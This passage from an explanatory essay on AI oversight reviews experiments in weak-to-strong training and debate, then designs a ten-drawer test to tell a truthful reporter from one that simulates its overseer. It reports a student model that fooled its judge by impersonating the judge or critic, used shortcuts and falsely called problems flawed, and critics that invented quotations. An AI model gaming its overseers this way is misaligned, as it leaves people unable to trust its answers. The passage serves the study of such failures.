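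|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Commonsense reading questions | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Preferred chatbot replies | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

On the science questions, the student closed 44% of the gap when its supervisors worked without help and 76% when they had it. On the last task, every model did about as well as a coin flip, so the 70% reported there means little.

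Lang and colleagues measure the gap from the unaided weak model. The students clearly surpassed that model, but we can't tell from these figures whether they also surpassed the helped supervisors. The student did slightly worse than the helped models if they labelled 93% of the science questions correctly, and slightly better if they labelled 92% correctly. We also can't tell from overall accuracy whether the student's remaining mistakes matched its supervisors'. The weak models had the advantage of training on correct answers, which a human overseer wouldn't have for the hardest scenes in the vault.

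Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment provides more evidence about copied errors. The judge solved only 66.7% of the test problems on its own, and the student it trained did better, whether or not a critic helped the judge. A student trained on correct answers reached 77.3%, and adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that student and the one trained by the unaided judge. These results compare the student with the judge at solving problems, so they do not establish that the student was better than the helped judge at marking answers.

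The student trained with the unaided judge fooled it partly by inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of cases. Its accuracy then declined. When a critic helped the judge, the student did not use these tricks late in training, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a similar experiment, in which the student's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

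When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the data, training on correct answers produced a large gap between the rewards for familiar and unfamiliar problems. The gap grew much less with training on the judge's approval. They conclude that learning to convince a judge, including by exploiting it, generalises more easily than learning to do the mathematics. A judge may have the same weakness on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. This supports the worry that training will find a simulator, because a reporter may need only a few examples to learn a rule about the overseer. However, the mathematics student had to learn new skills, while a reporter can draw on a predictor that already understands the scene.

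Kenton and colleagues also varied the amount of help. They weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the student was least accurate when the judge saw only a solution, more accurate when there was also a critique, and most accurate when the student could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's student did almost as well as the ordinary judge's student did with only a critique. However, the critic often invented quotations, and the student used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals.

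More rounds of debate do not always provide more help. Elasky and colleagues, who measured the judge's labels without training a student on them, found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference. In their experiments, labels with and without rebuttals would not count as two useful levels of oversight. Where debate did help, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by about 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. That is useful for training a reporter, because approving a wrong answer rewards the reporter for a mistake.

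Help can also introduce errors. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.56 when the critic was wrong. For two other pairs of models, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47 and from 0.78 to 0.52. Critics tend to be wrong about harder questions, which may explain part of the drop. The judge and critic in each pair also came from the same family of models, so they may share weaknesses. Still, a student that learned to predict such a judge would learn some of the critic's mistakes.

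According to research that *Trust Functions* reviews, a student may inherit some of its supervisor's systematic errors and learn nothing from the labels about features that the supervisor cannot represent. Likewise, in the vault, no label from *H*(3) can convey the physical effect behind plan 101, although the predictor may already know about it.

Giving the most accurate overseer the most weight may also be a mistake. Li and Cai showed that equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. They also prove that weights based only on the supervisors' raw errors can be arbitrarily worse for a linear student than the best weights. The form of the help matters too. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge.

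### An experiment with three answer keys

None of these experiments compares the student with an overseer who has more help but is still wrong. A student that outperforms its supervisor might be reporting what it knows or predicting what a better supervisor would say. To tell which, researchers would need three answers for each test scene: one from an overseer with the level of help used in training, one from an overseer with more help, and the correct answer.

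The question also needs more than two possible answers. If the only choices are "in the room" and "gone", all overseers who are wrong give the same answer, so researchers cannot tell from a reporter's wrong answer which overseer it is simulating. The machine described earlier, which carries a diamond into one of ten drawers, avoids this problem. The camera shows the gears and a lamp whose colour depends on their movement, but not the drawers.

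*H*(1) is an overseer whose assistants have explained the gears. *H*(2) has also learned that a worn clutch can slip. Neither knows that a hot gear can skip a tooth. The predictor trains on plenty of unlabelled footage that shows the gears, the slipping and the skipping. It learns about the slipping and the skipping because they sometimes change the lamp's colour. The numbers below are examples.

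| Test scene | Truth | *H*(1)'s answer | *H*(2)'s answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn clutch, cool gear | Drawer 7 | Drawer 1 | Drawer 7 |
| Worn clutch, hot gear | Drawer 7 | Drawer 1 | Drawer 3 |

Scenes with a cool gear correspond to an ordinary test against a stronger overseer. A reporter that answers "Drawer 7" in these scenes can't be a simulator of *H*(1), but it could be a translator or a simulator of *H*(2). In scenes with a hot gear, the three reporters each give a different answer.

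The experiment would run as follows:

1. The researchers train the predictor and check that it forecasts the lamp correctly in the test scenes. Otherwise, a wrong answer might only mean that the predictor does not understand hot gears.
2. They train the reporter on *H*(1)'s labels, using only scenes without a worn clutch or a hot gear. *H*(1) is right about all of these, so the labels favour no reporter over another.
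3. They test the reporter on scenes with both a worn clutch and a hot gear, choosing scenes in which each overseer's mistaken account still fits the colour of the lamp.
4. They count how often the reporter's answer matches each of the three keys. Random guessing would match each key about one time in ten.
5. They repeat the training many times from different starting points, without using the test scenes to decide which reporters to keep.

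Christiano and colleagues' original counterexample predicts that some reporters will answer "drawer 1". To test the Alignment Research Center's extension of it, the researchers would add an unaided overseer, *H*(0), and train the reporter on labels from both *H*(0) and *H*(1), each marked with its level. They would then ask the reporter for the answer at level 2 or above. If it answered "drawer 3", it would have learned to predict a better overseer without learning to tell the truth.

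The arguments about length and running time also imply that translators should become rarer as the predictor grows, provided its concepts get harder to translate too. Translators should become more common if overseers receive help that takes a lot of computation to simulate, such as a new search for each question. Putting recordings of *H*(2)'s lessons in the predictor's training data should make simulators of *H*(2) more common. Experiments that varied these conditions would be more informative than a single success with a small predictor.

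An answer of "Drawer 7" would still not be conclusive, because the reporter could be simulating an *H*(3) who knows about hot gears. The researchers could make this less likely by excluding from the training data any description of how a person would reason about hot gears. They could also add another effect that *H*(3) does not know about and repeat the test.

An easy way to begin might be to extend the Python programs that Roger and colleagues used to represent the vault, so that the diamond could be in any of ten drawers instead of just present or missing. Researchers could run each program to find out where the diamond really is, and use simple programs with known blind spots in place of the overseers. They would then have to repeat the experiment with human overseers, because people's mistakes are less regular than those of such programs, and Carro and colleagues caution against assuming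 that help works as well for AI supervisors as it does for people.
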